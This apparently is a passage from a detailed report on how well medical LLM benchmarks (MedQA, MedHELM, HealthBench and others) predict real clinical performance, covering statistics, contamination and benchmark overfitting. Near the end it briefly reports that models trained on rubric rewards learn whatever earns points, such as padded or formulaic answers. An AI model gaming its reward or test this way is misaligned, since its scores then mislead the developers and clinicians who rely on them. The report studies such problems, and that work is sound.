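*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied the method to 156 models and ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores, and every loading was above 0.76. Any two of these benchmarks should therefore have a correlation of at least 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.58, and a typical pair about 0.75. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used a closely related method on 19 models with results on five benchmarks and found an even stronger pattern, with one component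 accounting for 90% of the variation. In an earlier study of 591 models, Ilić and Gignac put the figure at 66%.

These are strong relationships, and they give an evaluator a good reason to expect some agreement between a broad test and a new task. How much this helps depends on how far apart the models are. Suppose that scores on both tests follow a normal distribution and that their correlation is r. If one model leads another by d standard deviations on the broad test, the probability that it is also better at the task is

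Φ(rd / √(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Lead on the broad test | Probability of being better at the task, r = 0.44 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 51% | 53% |
| 1 standard deviation | 64% | 79% |
| 2 standard deviations | 76% | 95% |

Even when broad scores and scores on a single task have a correlation of 0.75, a tiny lead on the broad score predicts which model will do better on the task only slightly better than chance. A lead of two standard deviations is a much more reliable predictor.

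### Why the common factor is a weak guide between similar models

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2026) argues that the common factor is largely a proxy for model size. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so their scores on different tests rise together. Similarly, schoolchildren with bigger feet tend to know more words because they are older, but shoe size would not help in guessing which of two ten-year-olds knows more words.

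Kearns proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size influences its abilities, which in turn influence its scores, with some measurement error. The statistical model fits results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores, better than an ordinary factor model does, and it no longer contains the dominant factor. It also predicts scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an approach based on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a language model's size and its performance.

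The public health scores are consistent with this argument. Llama 3 70B beat its 8B version by 21 percentage points in genetics and 25 on contact reports, so the exam was a good guide to which of the two to use. But among the five models with at least 70 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the tasks was only 0.15. Five models are too few to prove the argument.

A correlation that comes mainly from size can still be useful to someone choosing between a large and a small model. It is less useful to a hospital that has already narrowed its choice to the leading models. Their broad scores lie close together, which lowers the correlation even if the underlying relationship stays the same. If the spread of broad scores shrinks to a fraction u of its original size, the expected correlation becomes

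r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.75 across all models falls to about 0.27 among models whose scores have a quarter of the original spread. The top twenty models on LegalBench, all within three points of each other, are such a group.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the common factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* based its 90% figure on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, which don't show how strongly sorting a hospital's messages depends on the same factor. Even some general benchmarks correlate weakly with each other. The correlation between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was only 0.04, although this figure may come from as few as five models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the strength of the common factor partly as a problem with current evaluation,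 because many benchmarks largely measure the same thing.

### MedQA questions and patient records

Alaa and colleagues tested the criterion validity of a broad medical exam directly. They wanted to know whether a model that answers a MedQA question correctly can use the same knowledge on real patients. Their method had four steps:

1. They took the correct answer to each MedQA question and classified it as a drug or a diagnosis.
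2. They converted it to a standard code, from RxNorm for drugs or SNOMED for diagnoses.
3. They searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten progress notes in which a doctor had written that drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan".
4. They tested the models on the questions and the matching patient cases, and calculated α.

α = P(correct on a real case | correct on the matching MedQA question)

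For example, if a model answers 500 questions correctly, those questions have 5,000 matching records. If it gets 2,500 of these records right, α is 0.5.

The table gives Alaa and colleagues' results. They do not report the last column, but it can be calculated from the others if all the figures cover the same questions and records. Overall accuracy on the records is then the average of α and the accuracy on records matching missed questions, weighted by the shares of questions the model got right and wrong.

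| Model | MedQA | Patient records | α | Records matching missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Alaa and colleagues would expect α to approach 1 if MedQA had perfect criterion validity. Its highest value was 0.56, and it was never much higher than the model's overall accuracy on the records. They conclude that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict a correct decision on a similar patient.

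The last column is more favourable to the exam. PMY MedLlama was right on 45% of the records that matched questions it had answered correctly, but only about 9% of the others. Biomerge, JSL MedLlama and Orpomed also did much better on records that matched questions they had answered correctly. The exam therefore seems to indicate something about which conditions and drugs a model can handle. Part of the difference may arise because some conditions are easy to recognise in both exams and records.

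An evaluator choosing a model needs to compare models rather than questions, and MedQA scores predicted the models' ranking on records poorly. The rank correlation between exam scores and accuracy on records is −0.04 in Alaa and colleagues' table, although they describe the relationship as a modest correlation. Llama 3 ranked first of the seven models on the records but sixth on the exam. PMY MedLlama scored highest on the exam and tied for fourth on the records.

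α cannot show whether an exam ranks models well. If every model were exactly half as accurate on records as on MedQA, the exam would rank them perfectly even though α might be only 0.5.

The correlation of −0.04 is weak evidence. With only seven models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.7, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction. All seven models are old, and five came from the top of a leaderboard for medical models. Developers may have tuned those five for exam questions. If so, their MedQA scores would overstate their ability compared with general models such as Llama 3.

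GPT-4's score is particularly hard to interpret because the model often gave no answer on the real records. Alaa and colleagues do not say how often. If it had answered only half of them, its 28% overall accuracy would mean 56% accuracy on those it answered, better than any other model's overall result. Leaving GPT-4 out raises the rank correlation only to 0.12, so its missing answers do not fully explain the disagreement.

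The paper is also inconsistent about the MedQA ranking. Its text ranks GPT-4 first, but its table puts PMY MedLlama four points ahead. This error doesn't affect the paper's contrast between GPT-4 and Llama 3, since GPT-4 beat Llama 3 on the exam and lost to it on the records.

The matching is also imperfect. If the correct answer to an exam question is that aspirin caused a stomach bleed, the search might return notes about patients who take aspirin after a heart attack, which require different knowledge. Alaa and colleagues accept that matching on the answer may not be the best measure of clinical similarity. MedQA's answer options may also explain part of the drop from exam scores to accuracy on records, since every model's exam accuracy fell when they added more options.

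They also checked MedQA's content validity, meaning how well its questions represent the work it is supposed to cover. They sorted the questions and clinical notes into 15 kinds of situation, such as making a diagnosis, managing treatment and considering side effects. MedQA covers a range of these but has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. It should therefore be less useful to a hospital that wants help adjusting patients' treatment than to one that wants suggested diagnoses. A program that identifies medical terms also found far more of them in the real notes than in the exam cases.

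### How few models are too few

Studies that compare a medical benchmark with clinical performance are rare, and some use even fewer models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedCheck, a checklist of 46 criteria for judging medical benchmarks, each scored 0 (not met), 1 (partly met) or 2 (fully met). One criterion is whether a benchmark's scores correlate with real clinical performance. Of the 56 benchmarks the team assessed, only 21 used scenarios that closely resembled real practice.

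Chen, Yu and colleagues cite Alaa and colleagues as having demonstrated a poor correlation between benchmarks and real-world performance, but seven models and one exam are too little evidence for that conclusion. The correlations in the MedCheck paper itself are even weaker evidence because they come from three models. Three models can be ranked in only six orders, so two unrelated tests would produce the same ranking one time in six by chance.

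Ordinary correlations, which use the scores instead of the ranks, are no more reliable with so few models. If two tests are unrelated and their scores follow a normal distribution, three models will produce a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time. The correlation would have to be at least 0.997 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. More questions per test would make each model's score more precise but would not make up for having so few models.

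### Overall winners in MedHELM

With MedHELM, a broad suite, readers can check whether the model with the best overall result also leads in particular kinds of medical work. The journal paper on MedHELM reports results for nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on 37 benchmarks, which represent the 121 tasks on MedHELM's list.

The suite ranks models by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model has the better score. It compares each model with the eight others on each of 37 benchmarks, for a total of 296 comparisons per model. DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini tied for first place with 66%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 63%. Gemini 1.5 Pro came last with 23%.

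A win by one point counts as much as a win by thirty, so win rates can make models look further apart than they are. The average scores of the nine models ranged only from 0.68 to 0.77. GPT-4o had a higher average score than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.74 against 0.73) but a lower win rate (58% against 63%). Win rates also depend on which other models are in the comparison. They always average about 50%, and adding a very weak model would raise the others' win rates without any of them improving.

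| Category | Benchmarks | Range of scores | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 8 | 0.76–0.89 | DeepSeek R1 |
| Clinical note generation | 6 | 0.74–0.85 | DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini |
| Clinical decision support | 12 | 0.63–0.77 | o3-mini |
| Medical research assistance | 6 | 0.65–0.75 | o3-mini |
| Administration and workflow | 5 | 0.53–0.63 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

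At this level, the overall score was a fairly good guide. In four of the five categories, at least one of the two overall winners led, and in administration both scored 0.61, only 0.02 behind the best model. But GPT-4o mini, seventh overall, also scored 0.61 in administration, and running it through the whole suite cost less than half as much. A hospital that needed a model only for administration would therefore have had little reason to pay for either winner.

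Comparing scores between categories is riskier. MedHELM attributes the high scores for notes and patient communication to the models' strength in natural language. But many of those benchmarks use a jury of three LLMs to score free text, while others require an exact match. The difference between a score of 0.85 from a jury and 0.61 from exact matching may reflect marking standards as much as ability.

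In their preprint, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) checked the jury against clinicians on 56 responses from two benchmarks. Agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly higher than the 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. The confidence interval for the jury's figure runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so the comparison is very imprecise.

The number of benchmarks also limits what MedHELM can establish about particular jobs. In 15 of the 22 subcategories, the result comes from a single benchmark, so a weakness in that benchmark affects the whole subcategory. MedHELM lists the hospital's task, sorting patients' messages, under patient communication, but the score for that category also covers tasks such as writing care instructions and explaining diseases. DeepSeek R1's 0.89 is therefore not an estimate of how many messages it would route correctly.

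Overall rankings can also change when a suite's designers add more tests of one kind. In the preprint, which had 35 benchmarks, DeepSeek R1 ranked first with 66%, ahead of o3-mini with 64%. Adding two benchmarks in clinical decision support, o3-mini's strongest area relative to the other models, put the two models in a tie.

The journal paper also compares MedHELM with two general leaderboards, LM Arena and HELM. Gemini 2.0 Flash was at the 86th percentile on the general leaderboards but the 44th on MedHELM, and GPT-4o was at the 80th and 56th, respectively. The MedHELM team concludes that general benchmarks cannot reliably predict performance on medical tasks.

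These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the percentiles do not come from the same group of models. On MedHELM, the 44th percentile means sixth place out of nine, and all nine were well-known models. The general percentiles cannot be ranks among nine models, since none of them is a multiple of one ninth. The same performance can earn a lower percentile against stronger models. Researchers would have to rank the same nine models on both tests to learn whether Gemini 2.0 Flash is worse at medicine than its general scores suggest.

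Studies that gave the same models every test provide better evidence that rankings change. In the benchmark from Zhao and colleagues, for example, the models ranked in a different order on guideline questions than on patient cases.

### Exam scores and doctors' own questions

A study published in June 2026 found much closer agreement between an exam and a real task. Vishwanath and colleagues, in the journal *Nature Medicine*, compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two specialised tools that answer doctors' questions. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, a news report on the study, describes three tests:

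- 500 questions from MedQA
- 500 tasks from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics by doctors
- 100 questions that doctors at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, had put to an internal GPT system in their daily work

Twelve doctors rated the answers to the 100 real questions on a scale from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. Three doctors rated each answer.

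| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Doctors' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The five systems ranked in the same order on MedQA as they did in the doctors' assessment. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would match by chance once in 120 times. The general models ranked above the specialised tools in both rankings, which a buyer who trusted a medical label might not have expected.

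But MedQA scores poorly predicted the size of the differences between systems in the doctors' ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenEvidence were only three questions apart out of 500 on MedQA, but they had one of the largest gaps between neighbouring systems on the doctors' questions. Gemini led Claude by 36 exam questions but by only 0.10 points in the doctors' ratings.

The agreement may be close partly because the tasks are similar. Both involve answering a written medical question in a single response, whereas Alaa and colleagues compared exam questions with decisions based on long clinical notes. Specialised training can also improve exam scores more than performance on other tasks. In *PsychiatryBench*, a set of psychiatric tests, the medical model MedGemma had one of the best multiple-choice scores, 87.4%, but was less competitive with leading general models at writing management plans.

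The makers of both specialised tools objected to the study. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence called for the study to be retracted, arguing that the general models had probably seen the public test questions in training. The journal's reviewers had raised the same problem, and Vishwanath and colleagues had added the 100 doctors' questions in response to the reviewers. Two outside experts, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, considered these questions the most compelling part of the study, although Ghassemi thought that doctors' ratings would favour models that write fluently.

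OpenEvidence also accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, because it had refused their request for access to its system for an in-house medical AI. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, said they stood by their results and had disclosed their interests as the rules required.

A second study reached the opposite conclusion about the specialised tool. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. They had 149 doctors compare pairs of answers from OpenEvidence and three general models without knowing which system had written them. Each doctor judged questions from their own specialty. The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost, with ties counting as neither. For accuracy,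 the results were:

- OpenEvidence: +24.7
- Claude Opus 4.8: −1.5
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: −2.1
- GPT-5.5: −21.1

OpenEvidence also came first for clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. The company, which had an interest in the result, supplied the questions and ran the survey, although the researchers had no ties to it and agreed the plan for collecting data. Only 1.8% of the 12,000 doctors the company emailed responded. Doctors without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, but by a smaller margin. Answer length also affected the results. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons.

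Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors may ask OpenEvidence different questions than they ask a general chatbot. If so, each study's results may be correct for its own questions, and "answering doctors' questions" is too broad a description of the task. But this cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because OpenEvidence also came first on the 187 HealthBench questions that Feng and colleagues tested, while in the earlier study it trailed all three general models on HealthBench.

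Vishwanath and colleagues scored HealthBench with a panel of three AI models, while Feng and colleagues used doctors. But when Feng and colleagues had LLMs repeat the doctors' comparisons, the LLMs mostly agreed on which system was best, so replacing doctors with LLMs probably did not cause the reversal by itself. Other possible causes are newer versions of some systems and direct comparisons in place of rubrics.

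This disagreement makes it harder to say how well any exam predicts the task. MedQA's ranking exactly matches the one from the doctors' ratings in New York, but it would have misplaced OpenEvidence for the doctors in the other study. Vishwanath and colleagues have not released all of their doctors' questions. Feng and colleagues have published their questions, answers and ratings, so other researchers can score the same answers with a rubric and see whether the order changes.

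## Broad tests in model development

A hospital chooses a model only occasionally, but a company that develops one may train dozens of versions before releasing any. After each change to the training data or method, the company has to decide whether the new version is better than the last. It rarely has time to ask doctors to rate every version's answers, so it relies on tests that a computer can run and score.

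### What a developer needs from a test

A test used in model development should be cheap and follow a fixed procedure, so that developers can run it often and compare the results with those of earlier versions and rival models. It should detect small gains, because most changes improve a model only slightly. It should also cover enough areas to show whether a gain in one has caused a loss in another.

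Exam-style benchmarks and task suites meet most of these needs. Once experts have written the questions and the answer key, rerunning MedQA takes only the computing time for 1,273 short answers. With *HealthBench* in Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests, a developer can run a much larger medical test with a single command. Free-text answers take more time and money to mark. Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks* tested 46 models on 14 benchmarks with checkable answers, but ran the open-ended benchmarks on only a selection of the best performers because of time and cost.

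A broad evaluation suits a developer who doesn't know how customers will use the model. The same model might explain test results to patients, draft letters for insurers or check drug doses. Nobody can test every use, and a developer who tested only one might improve the model at that task while making it worse at others. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran evaluations in software engineering, mathematics, professional work, healthcare and several other areas, and compared the results with those of Claude Opus 4.8.

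### The arithmetic of small gains

Suppose a model answers 90% of MedQA's 1,273 test questions correctly. The standard error of a proportion p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,273) = 0.0084. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 1.6 percentage points.

A new version that scores 91% answers about 13 more questions correctly. If the two versions had taken separate tests of this size, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 2.3 points, so a one-point gain could easily be due to chance. Each test would need about 6,600 questions to reduce the margin to one point.

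Giving both versions the same questions works much better because, as in McNemar's test, only the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong affect the difference. If the new version gains b of these questions and loses c, the margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With 25 questions gained and 12 lost, the margin is 0.9 points, slightly less than the gain of 1.0. If the new version had gained 63 questions and lost 50, the net gain would still be 13, but the margin would be 1.6 points. Testing both versions on the same questions therefore helps most when they behave alike, as successive versions of one model often do.

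A model can also answer the same question differently on different runs. McKinney and colleagues suggest repeating each case several times and keeping settings fixed. Repetition reduces this noise but does not make up for too few questions.

A loss in one area is harder to detect than a loss in the overall score, because each area has fewer questions. If 60 of the questions concern kidney disease, a score of 90% on them has a margin of error of about 7.6 points. Even if nothing has changed, a developer who checks 20 areas at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm.

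### HealthBench

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a broad medical test like MedQA, except that the model has to write its own answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on its 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Some conversations are with members of the public and others with clinicians. The model under test writes the next reply, and another LLM marks it against a rubric that doctors wrote for that conversation. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, or about ten per conversation.

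*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points. The score is the net points divided by the maximum possible. Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C. An invented rubric might award 10 points for telling the parent to get emergency care now, 5 for asking about feeding and breathing, and 3 for explaining why fever is more dangerous at this age. It might deduct 6 for suggesting ibuprofen. A reply that tells the parent to get emergency care now and explains the danger earns 13 of 18 points, or 72%. If it also suggests ibuprofen, it earns 7 points, or 39%.

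OpenAI has used HealthBench mainly to compare its own models. At the benchmark's launch, GPT-4o scored 32% and o3, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 60%. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, the company also uses it to assess ChatGPT's health answers, while doctors review outputs, identify kinds of failure and develop new criteria.

HealthBench has three other versions. HealthBench Hard contains difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses criteria that at least two doctors have validated. HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) describes this version as covering consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research.

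The table gives scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI adjusts the scores for answer length, and the unadjusted scores are in brackets.

| Version | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 (58.4) | 57.0 (55.6) | 58.3 (56.9) |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 (33.8) | 33.1 (31.1) | 36.6 (34.2) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 (95.7) | 95.5 (95.3) | 95.5 (95.4) |
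| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 (57.2) | 60.5 (64.1) | 64.7 (68.2) |

The three models score nearly the same on the original test, but their scores on HealthBench Professional span almost 13 points. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring progress among leading models. In its internal tests, gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on other held-out tests much better than gains on the original did.

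A model's score on a benchmark can change with how the test is run. Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools, listed Astra's score on HealthBench Professional as 63.4 at launch. OpenAI later found that it had misconfigured the test and raised the score to 64.7. The error had hidden almost a third of Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol. Results from different laboratories can vary even more. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, gives GPT-5.6 Sol a length-adjusted score of 41.2 on HealthBench Hard, compared with OpenAI's 33.1. The KMed report tested the models without extended reasoning, and other settings may also have differed. A developer should therefore rerun rival models under its own settings instead of copying their published scores.

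Vellum's figures also show why coverage matters. Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9 on HealthBench Professional, and the later Claude Fable 5.1 scored 56.6. Yet on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, the later model scored slightly higher when both could use tools (65.0% against 63.8%). That exam alone would not have revealed a possible loss in medicine. It is hard to tell how much of the HealthBench drop is real without a margin of error or the lengths of the answers.

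### Long answers and missing work

The Stanford paper *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* calls HealthBench a valuable stress test for chatbots that work on their own, but makes two main criticisms. The first is that the rubrics reward exhaustive, risk-averse answers, whereas a clinician working with an assistant wants a back-and-forth exchange that accounts for context. The second is that HealthBench leaves out much of clinicians' daily structured work, such as reviewing orders and writing notes.

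OpenAI accepts that longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, and that developers could use length to raise scores without making the model more useful. Its adjustment takes 2,000 characters as the standard length:

adjusted score = unadjusted score − k × (length − 2,000) / 500

The length penalty k is 1.47 points for HealthBench Professional, 2.99 for HealthBench and 3.92 for HealthBench Hard. Astra's answers on HealthBench Professional averaged 3,185 characters, so the penalty lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points.

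This adjustment can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.5 led the other two models in the table on HealthBench before the adjustment and came last after it. KMed-31B, whose answers on HealthBench Hard averaged about 4,100 characters, led GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 before the adjustment. Afterwards it scored 25.3, behind Claude Opus 5 with 32.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 41.2.

Length may also explain why GPT-5, oddly, outscored Astra in OpenAI's own results. In 2025, OpenAI reported 67.2 on HealthBench and 46.2 on HealthBench Hard for the reasoning version of GPT-5, well above Astra's unadjusted scores a year later. At OpenAI's current penalty rates, answers 1,500 to 1,700 characters longer than Astra's would explain gaps of about this size. Changes in the settings or the marking could also have contributed.

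*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) partly defends rubrics. In its experiment, longer answers to the same question usually scored higher. But one model's answers were about 230 characters long and another's about 520, and their average scores were almost equal, at 0.875 and 0.868. The paper concludes that the judges rewarded answers for meeting more criteria, not for length itself.

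OpenAI's length penalty does not fully answer MedHELM's objection, which is about the content of the criteria. If a rubric lists twelve things a reply could mention and a doctor needs only two, a reply limited to those two will score low, and one that covers all twelve will be tedious to read. The penalty also deducts as much for a useful warning as for padding of the same length.

HealthBench Professional, which appeared after the MedHELM paper, partly addresses the second criticism because it includes documentation and research. However, it still consists of conversations, so a developer who wants to know whether a model can assign billing codes or query a database of patient records needs other tests.

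*GAPS* (2025) criticises the content of the rubrics because doctors chose and weighted the criteria without giving a clear reason for each choice or linking it to medical evidence. It proposes generating rubrics from clinical guidelines instead, which would make the weights easier to justify but would help less with questions the guidelines don't cover.

A rubric can also miss an error that its writers did not foresee. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested whether rubrics could distinguish original answers from versions with planted false statements. On HealthBench, questions with more criteria produced fewer ties between the two versions, but beyond a certain point extra criteria no longer improved detection.

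### How a broad test wears out

One reason a test can stop separating good models from bad ones is saturation, when the leading models score too high to be told apart. In April 2026, o1 led Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard with 96.52%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 96.38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 96.37%. On 1,273 questions, the gap between first and third would be about two questions. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models. In September, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the company's Darwin model had scored 100%.

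A perfect score leaves no room to measure improvement, and the last few points may not reflect medical ability. If 1% of the answers in the key were wrong, a model would have to choose about 13 wrong answers to score 100% on a test of MedQA's size.

The usual remedy is a harder format, such as free-text answers instead of multiple choice. Tests in these formats can also stop distinguishing between strong models, and at much lower scores. OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for leading models, although its best adjusted score in the table is only 58.3. If doctors disagree about what a good reply should contain, or the marking is inconsistent, even an excellent model will not get close to 100%.

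Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose a model could answer 80% of a test's questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a random 30% of the test. It will score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 80% = 86%. If an earlier version had the same ability but had not seen the questions, the developer will measure a six-point gain that does not benefit patients.

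McKinney and colleagues warn that public benchmarks may enter training data. Comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training data end can help detect this. McKinney and colleagues cite *LiveMedBench*, a 2026 benchmark that keeps adding recent clinical cases to allow this comparison. Its preprint reported that 84% of the models tested did worse on cases that appeared after their training data ended. That pattern suggests contamination, although the later cases may also have been harder.

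Refreshing the questions makes memorised answers less useful but also makes scores from different months harder to compare. The developer therefore has to rerun older models on the new questions, which may be impossible if a rival has withdrawn its model.

Keeping questions private avoids this problem. MedHELM does not release 14 of its datasets, partly to protect patients and partly to keep the questions out of training data. Developers submit a model, and the MedHELM team runs it in a secure environment and publishes the scores. A model that does much better on the public datasets than on comparable private ones may have been trained on the public questions. However, outsiders cannot check the private questions for mistakes.

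Even private cases may become less secure after their first use, especially if the evaluator sends them to a system that runs on a company's own servers. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over NOHARM, a benchmark of 1,100 real clinical cases. Doximity's tool came first, and the head of its competitor OpenEvidence objected that a rigorous study "does not allow AIs with perfect memories to ask for 're-tests.'" The objection does not show that Doximity's tool had remembered anything, but an evaluator could avoid the dispute by using new cases for a second test.

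A test can also lose its value when developers optimise towards it, even if no question enters the training data. They may repeatedly adjust a model until its score improves more than the ability the test is supposed to measure. Suppose a developer creates 20 equally good versions of a model, and chance moves their scores with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will on average be about 1.9 points above their true level, which will look like progress if the developer reports it.

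*MDIA* (2026) describes a deliberate adjustment of this kind. Its developers tested a system of cooperating LLM agents on HealthBench Professional. After examining how scores varied with answer length in 525 samples, they instructed the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the score rose. The shorter length alone reduces the length penalty by 4.7 points.

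Doctors may well prefer the shorter answers, so the change could be a real improvement. But the developers chose the target to suit the benchmark's penalty, and they cannot tell from its score whether doctors would prefer 2,500 characters to 1,500. In their data, answers below 2,000 characters scored worst because they left out points that the rubrics rewarded.

The risk is greater when developers use rubrics as the reward during training, because the model learns whatever earns points. *Health-SCORE* (2026) checked for one likely symptom, longer answers. After training, the model's answers averaged 364 tokens (words or parts of words), down from 683 for the original model. The paper warns that shorter answers do not rule out other shortcuts. It recommends scoring answers against criteria that people wrote independently, looking for repetitive or formulaic answers, using adversarial test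 cases and updating the rubrics periodically. A developer can also save one test until just before release, so that months of small adjustments cannot fit the model to it.

### When development needs narrow tests

A company developing a model for one product can test more narrowly from the start. In MedHELM, the models were best at extracting specific information from clinical notes but struggled to assign billing codes and calculate medical values. Vals AI makes a similar distinction between writing medical documentation, where it sees diminishing returns from further improvement, and medical coding, where models must apply precise rules reliably. A company that is fine-tuning a model to assign billing codes should test that task after every change, because a rise in a general medical score could come entirely from better note-writing.

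Developers of general models also need narrow tests when they know of a particular weakness. OpenAI made several such tests from HealthBench to track specific kinds of error. The table shows the broad scores alongside error rates that OpenAI published for four of its 2024 and 2025 models. GPT-5 main is the version that answers without extended reasoning.

| Measure | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 main | GPT-5 thinking |
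|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench score, unadjusted | 32.0 | 59.8 | 54.3 | 67.2 |
| Inaccuracies in difficult conversations | 15.8% | 12.9% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Errors in urgent situations | 20.6% | 3.4% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Failures to adjust for global health context | 13.7% | 6.2% | 5.3% | 0.0% |

The broad score would have misled anyone who cared mainly about accuracy. The o3 model beat GPT-5 main by 5.5 points on HealthBench, but its inaccuracy rate in difficult conversations was more than three times as high. A reply can earn many points for completeness and still contain a false statement. The narrow tests also show where the reasoning version of GPT-5 improved on o3, while the HealthBench scores (67.2 against 59.8) show only that it improved overall. However, measuring very low error rates requires large samples, so the 0.0% result does not mean that the model never fails in this way.

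Once a developer has fixed a weakness, a later change can bring it back. Software engineers guard against this with regression tests, which rerun previously failed cases on every new version. OpenAI does something similar with ChatGPT conversations in which users have reported factual errors. It checks whether a new model makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. OpenAI cautions that these cases are unusually difficult, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

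Tests built from old failures can also exaggerate progress. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving a wrong dose in each of 1,000 conversations, and the developer collects the 100 or so in which it does. If the unchanged model answers those 100 again, it will get only about 10 wrong. The developer should therefore rerun the old version on the collected cases and compare the new version with that result.

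## Testing one task before deployment

A developer's error rates, however detailed, come from cases that the developer chose. A hospital that wants a model to sort its patient messages needs an error rate for its own messages, so it has to build its own test. Most of the work comes before running the model. The hospital has to define the job, collect cases, get experts to agree on the right answers, decide how much each kind of error matters, and set the pass mark and the number of cases.

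### The job and the cases

Defining the job means specifying the input, the output and the decision that depends on the result. For the hospital, the input could be the text of the message alone or the text plus the patient's appointments. The output could be one of the four desks, or the model could also be allowed to answer "not sure", which passes the message to a clerk. The evaluator then has to report how often the model gives that answer, because a model that passes every difficult message to a clerk makes few errors but saves little work. The decision could be to replace the clerks' sorting altogether or to let the model sort only at night.

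The test cases should be ones the model would have received in use. McKinney and colleagues suggest taking consecutive cases, since real practice includes unclear cases as well as textbook ones. Consecutive messages will include things like a photo with no text, a daughter's message about her father, a message with two requests, and "yes please" in reply to a question from last week. Someone choosing good examples by hand would probably leave these out.

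A random sample does not represent cases that the evaluator excluded before drawing it. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) used 100 randomly selected hospital stays of three to six days, so its results are weak evidence about discharge summaries for six-week stays.

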